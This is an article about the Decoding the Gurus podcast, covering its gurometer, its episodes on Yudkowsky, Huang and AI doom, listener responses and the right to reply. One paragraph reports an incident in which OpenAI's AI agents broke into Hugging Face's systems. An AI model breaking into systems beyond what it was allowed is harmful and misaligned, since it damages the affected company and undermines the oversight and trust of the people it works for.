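The hosts still made fun of Huang's economics. He expects AI to take over tedious tasks and new industries to replace the lost jobs, and the hosts picked out wellness spas as an example. He advises people whose jobs are disappearing to become "systems thinkers". New industries have replaced old ones before, but that is little help to a worker who can't wait twenty years or move to where the new jobs are.

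Both hosts shared Huang's impatience with people who present apocalyptic predictions as scientific findings. Their links include a 2016 talk in which Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon outperform them. Hospitals still employ radiologists, so the talk is a reason to doubt confident forecasts, even from people who know the technology well. The same doubt applies to Huang, who sounds as sure that AI won't end humanity as Yudkowsky is that it will, and Nvidia's sales depend on governments agreeing with him.

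### The hosts on large language models

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems trained to predict text. Browne was taking these systems seriously before the Yudkowsky episode. On 28 April 2023 he was the guest on another podcast's episode *GPT-4 with Matt Browne*, where he and the host discussed how OpenAI's latest model was "a whole new thing" compared with earlier ones and how the usual stories about AI were becoming outdated. After trying the model, the host felt that the two of them had played it down.

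The hosts have remained interested in what the models can do. In *Decoding Academia 34*, released on 12 February 2026, they discussed a 2025 paper by the psychologist Mickey Inzlicht and two colleagues. Participants in its experiments rated AI replies as more compassionate than replies from people, including trained crisis workers. The finding counts against the view that chatbots only produce bland imitations, but it concerns how readers judge the text and leaves open whether the software feels anything.

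The hosts disagree more about what kind of thing a language model is. Kavanagh's sympathy for Huang and Browne's doubts about how much engineers understand led them to argue over dogs, ants and the meaning of "unpredictable". The word can mean that an engineer can't predict a chatbot's next sentence, or that the engineer can't be confident it won't do anything terrible. The first can be true without the second, just as an owner can trust a dog without knowing where it will sniff next. Browne's doubt matters if the second is true. An ant colony shows why it might be, since someone who knows the habits of a single ant can still be surprised by what thousands do together.

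Three weeks before the Huang episode, on 4 October 2026, they released a discussion called "10% for AI Doom". They spent about 44 minutes on AI, beginning with an incident from that July in which AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They then discussed OpenAI's account of the incident, the incentives around AI safety and how worried people should be. It is unclear from the notes whose estimate the ten percent is. If all three estimates use the same definition of doom, it would be far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty and somewhat above Garfinkel's single-digit figure.

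Ten days later Browne revised his "p(doom)", shorthand for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. The sources for that episode include a song called "I'm Upping My P(Doom)", which may mean he raised his estimate or may just be a joke. They also include the boxed-human discussion from Yudkowsky's interview with Fridman, so the hosts returned to the thought experiment they had made fun of in 2023. The hosts also talked about becoming obsolete, productivity, and philosophical zombies, which are imaginary beings that behave exactly like conscious people but experience nothing.

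The hosts now have real incidents to discuss, which is the biggest change since 2023. The Hugging Face break-in is the sort of survivable failure that an optimist would expect to come first. It also shows that AI agents can do serious damage without being superintelligent. The hosts haven't settled into one camp, and Browne distrusts both easy reassurance and doom presented as established science.

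### Which complaints recur

The hosts' most frequent complaint is about the breadth of subjects these figures cover. They raised it with Yudkowsky's list of fields and with Thiel's mixture of theology, investing and medicine, and Harari's breadth made him look like a candidate guru. They have also compared both Yudkowsky and Thiel to Cassandra. The comparison suits Yudkowsky better because he makes one definite prediction. Thiel hedges almost everything and warns of two opposite disasters, so it would be hard to tell afterwards whether anyone should have listened.

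Their objection to presenting prophecy as science applies most literally to Thiel. In the Hoover interview, he endorsed Girard's description of the apocalypse as "just a scientific prediction" of what people are likely to do with ever more powerful technology. Yudkowsky at least sets out steps that a critic can dispute one at a time.

Other complaints apply to only one of the five. Only Johnson has a supplement line, and only Thiel was accused of COVID conspiracy theorizing. Harari appears in other people's conspiracy theories. The main concern about Huang is his commercial interest. The gurometer barely covers this, because its item on money is about exploiting followers, and Nvidia's customers are companies buying chips.

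## How listeners, subjects and critics responded

Little is recorded about how people received the Yudkowsky episode. One listener, who had heard only part of it, posted about it within weeks on an online forum for effective altruists. The listener had tried two or three earlier episodes and thought the hosts rambled and joked too much, though their judgements were harsh but fair. To this listener, the hosts' criticisms of Yudkowsky seemed reasonable but far from conclusive.

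Two replies were harder on Yudkowsky. The first commenter, who admitted to being ignorant of the topic, thought the many failed predictions of apocalypse justified demanding extraordinary evidence. The second argued that people have limited time to investigate such predictions, so it is understandable if they stop after looking into a leading advocate and finding poor science. This commenter's example was Yudkowsky's scenario in which someone mixes proteins for an AI and produces "diamondoid bacteria", a kind of microscopic machine. The commenter advised the AI safety movement to choose better arguments and spokespeople.

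That is sensible advice about how to spend one's time, but it doesn't settle the question. Yudkowsky is one of many advocates, and Garfinkel, who has a low opinion of his forecasts, still puts the risk at a few percent.

Nobody in the exchange thought the hosts had been too lenient or accused them of misunderstanding the technology. A post and two replies are too few to represent the audience, but they are slightly surprising. Many effective altruists work on AI risk, so one might have expected them to defend Yudkowsky.

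There is no sign that Yudkowsky came on the show to answer. He wasn't among the five people Kavanagh named in April 2026 as having used their right to reply. (That list had gaps, since it left out the writer Jamie Wheal, who had also taken up the offer.)

### Petrovič's objections to the list

Petrovič, the former cult member who annotated the gurometer's written notes in April 2022, didn't yet know the podcast or who the notes were about. He tried to guess, so his commentary became an accidental test of the list. The item on galaxy-brainness made him think of Deepak Chopra, well before the notes gave Chopra as an example of pseudo-profundity. Cultishness reminded him of the Catholic Church. At the item on grievance he switched to social justice activists, and the text still made sense when he reread it with "Social Justice activist" in place of "guru". He had to start guessing again when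 he reached Jordan Peterson's name.

The correct guess about Chopra supports the list, but the other guesses suggest that it also fits many people the hosts don't have in mind. According to the notes, gurus have these traits to a "heightened level", and Petrovič complained that he couldn't tell where that level begins. He wanted the hosts to compare the best genuine guru they could find with the best example of a fraud. Fixed examples like these would make the scores easier to compare, because without them a 4 for one speaker may not mean the same as a 4 for another.

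Petrovič also objected to the notes' account of gurus' motives. According to the notes, gurus "strategically utilise ambiguity" so that they can retreat from a claim later. Petrovič thought it more likely that they retreat as they go, without having planned it. Kavanagh's later view that most gurus are sincere brings him closer to Petrovič on this point.

Petrovič would judge gurus by how disillusioned the people who left them had become. When he left his cult, he heard the worst stories about its gurus from their former personal servants, while remote followers who had hardly met them idolised them most. None of the gurometer's eleven items covers this, and it would be hard to apply to a podcaster. Kavanagh pointed out in his Clearer Thinking interview that online followers seldom live near the person they follow and can easily move on to someone else, so many of them may have little to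 report when they leave.

Petrovič asked readers not to take his commentary too seriously. He had worked from an old version of the notes and later found a newer one in David Fuller's long commentary on the podcast. He said he would have written something different if he had read the newer version first.

### Style and truth

People sometimes call Petrovič himself a guru, partly because he has gone barefoot 99 percent of the time since 2006. He opened a 2002 series of articles by arguing that squatting is the natural position for defecation. He says that after 20 years, seven reprints of his book and a documentary, the idea is more widely accepted in science and everyday life. A scorer might well give him a high mark for revolutionary theories. His going barefoot has no bearing on whether he is right about squatting, which depends on physiology.

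Kavanagh told Greenberg that people without expertise in a field are usually better off trusting the consensus than an outsider, especially in medicine. People remember the lone doctor who proved everyone wrong because such cases are exceptional. He admits that the replication crisis, in which researchers repeated many published studies and failed to get the same results, was not an exceptional case. But he thinks the remedy is stricter methods, and that proponents of alternative theories usually use weaker methods than the scientists they attack.

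Kavanagh also suggested testing whether critics of science want better evidence by seeing if they take an interest in how to get it. Scientists who want more reliable research have promoted pre-registration, which means publishing a plan for a study before doing it. Kavanagh has never seen the gurus he follows discuss such reforms, though they often cite the replication crisis to discredit scientists.

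This advice works best where there is a consensus. AI specialists disagree about doom, so a listener can't simply side with the experts against Yudkowsky.

### A true warning and a false one

The Cassandra item, as the notes describe it, covers more than gloomy forecasts. Gurus dwell on the predictions that came true and leave out the ones that didn't. They believe that the world "lurches from calamity to calamity" because the public won't listen to them, and that followers help make the world a better place by promoting them. Someone could do all of this and still be giving a correct warning.

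Suppose two engineers, Marta and Joan, each warn that a different dam will burst within five years, and the authorities ignore both. Both are angry and certain, and both mention an earlier warning that came true but leave out one that failed. A scorer who heard them would have to give them the same mark for the Cassandra complex, and the same total if they sounded alike in every other way. If Marta's dam then burst and Joan's stood for another century, the difference would be in the dams' concrete, which the scorer could not have judged from how the engineers sounded.

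The score might still help a listener who heard only one of them, provided that people who talk this way are usually wrong. Suppose 100 engineers each warn about a dam and ten are right, and that 72 of the 90 who are wrong behave like Cassandras, as do six of the ten who are right. Six of the 78 Cassandras are then right, or just under 8 percent, compared with 10 percent of all the engineers, so the listener learns little from hearing an engineer talk this way. If only one of the ten correct engineers behaved that way, the chance that a Cassandra was right would be one in 73, or about 1.4 percent, and the listener would learn a lot.

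The hosts don't have comparable figures for people whose warnings proved correct, but there is reason to suspect the first case is closer to the truth. An engineer who correctly warns that a dam is unsafe and can't get anyone to inspect it has good reason to complain.

Kavanagh points out that the traits matter as a package, so one high mark doesn't make Marta a guru. But a person who warns of an ignored disaster is likely to get marks for grievance and hostility to the establishment too. If she also says that only she understands the dam, which may be true, she will get a high mark for self-aggrandisement.

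The conspiracy item has a similar weakness, because some conspiracies are real. Kavanagh and Greenberg discussed one involving the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Kavanagh accepts that Epstein ran a scheme in which abused girls brought in other girls, because court cases and victims' testimony document it. He does not accept that Epstein was a spy who helped create the QAnon conspiracy theory, because the released emails don't support it, and he said people should revise that view if better evidence comes out. He reached these conclusions by looking at the evidence for each claim, which is a good approach, but the gurometer contributes nothing to it.

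How a person acts after giving a warning can also be revealing. Kavanagh's example was the virologist Michael Worobey, who signed a public letter calling for a more thorough investigation of whether COVID came from a laboratory. Worobey then investigated it himself, concluded that the evidence strongly favoured an animal origin, and said he had perhaps been too hasty about his colleagues. If Joan had gone back to measure her dam, she might have withdrawn her warning in the same way, and a scorer who had heard only one or two of her talks would probably have missed it.

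### Two hosts and their jokes

Kavanagh and Browne choose the clips, discuss them and then give the scores. Because they have similar outlooks and have just spent hours discussing the speaker with each other, their agreement on a score is only weak evidence that it is right. They have been fairly open about this, and they once invited listeners to submit their own scores.

The hosts also make fun of themselves. In episode notes on My Podcast Data, they advertise their "most defensive response to a review to date" in September 2022 and a "somewhat grievance-heavy" opening a month later. The jokes play on traits the gurometer measures, but admitting to a bias doesn't correct it. A better check would be to have several people with different politics score the same clips independently. Someone else would also have to pick the clips, since almost anyone can look like a guru when judged by their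 worst ten minutes.

In *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made an angrier complaint about jokes, though the essay isn't about the Yudkowsky episode. He describes a five-year "wild-goose-chase" after theories about Atlantis, which he eventually gave up for the mainstream view. He is angry with the bloggers and podcasters who laughed at people for believing in Atlantis, but not with Graham Hancock, a popular writer on lost civilisations, whom he regards as well-meaning. He says the mockers were frauds if they didn't understand the arguments, and if they did, they could have saved him five years but found it more fun to insult him.

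He leaves out a third possibility, that a person can honestly trust archaeologists about Atlantis without having studied the arguments, much as Kavanagh advises people to trust doctors. This isn't fraud unless the person pretends to be an expert. But such a person has little to offer a believer who asks for reasons, and mocking the believer doesn't provide any.

The hosts do give reasons in their decodings, as when they explained what an underpowered trial is. The risk is greater with a subject like AI, because many listeners have never heard the argument being discussed. Someone frightened by the boxed-human story needs to know where it goes wrong, and the joke about killing all the aliens doesn't explain that. The explanation may come later in the three hours, but a listener who dislikes the banter might have switched off by then.

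### The right to reply

The hosts joke about the right to reply but treat it as a serious offer. In Decoding the Gurus' *Special* (2022), they traced it to "Section 7, paragraph 3, item 2" of an imaginary Gurometer Constitution and said it lets people answer the "insults, smears, and canards" in the show's take-downs. Their guest was Robert Wright, an American journalist who writes about evolution and religion. Their coverage of him had been almost entirely positive, so he had little to complain about and used the time to clarify the more speculative parts of his worldview. These included his ideas about teleology, the notion that natural processes have a purpose or direction.

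The Decoding the Gurus hosts had been, in their own words, "relatively scathing" about a video in which Jamie Wheal appeared. In the notes to their episode *Guru Right to Reply with Jamie Wheal*, they thanked him for taking the criticism with good grace and said the chat was pleasant. They agreed with him on a number of things, though their worldviews still differed a fair bit.

Sam Harris, an author and podcaster known for his atheism and his interest in meditation, has argued with the hosts at greater length. He first appeared on their podcast in October 2021, for just over three hours, before they had given him a full decoding. In *Special*, Kavanagh and Browne (2021) recalled that they had said some nice things about him and criticised him harshly. They objected in particular to a short episode of his own podcast in which he seemed to suggest that people had to practise introspective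 meditation to fully understand why his political views were correct.

They had reason to object. Meditation may well teach people about their own minds, and critics who have never tried it should be careful about dismissing what meditators report. But political opinions are also about other people and events, which anyone can investigate without meditating. If Harris's critics have to meditate before they can disagree with him, he can blame any remaining disagreement on their lack of practice.

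The hosts later decoded Harris in full, and he returned in February 2024 for another two hours and 14 minutes. According to Decoding the Gurus' *Sam Harris* (2024), they discussed the theory that COVID leaked from a laboratory, the motives of extremists, media coverage of the war in Gaza, and whether people apply criticism selectively. They also discussed what introspection can establish, as they had in 2021.

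The notes contain no correction or change to a score. On the laboratory leak, Kavanagh was still telling Greenberg two years later that the scientific evidence increasingly favoured an animal origin.

The right to reply is most useful to people who think the hosts have misunderstood them. Wright could explain what he meant by teleology better than anyone else could. The right is less useful when the disagreement is about facts, since two hours of conversation can't replace an examination of the evidence. The hosts also judge whether a reply has succeeded, in front of their own audience.

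A month after Harris's second appearance, the hosts joked that their listeners weren't as loyal as his. At least one long-standing fan of Harris, commenting on Wright's newsletter, Nonzero, called the hosts' criticisms of him "fair-minded and well reasoned" and thought they often described him extremely accurately.
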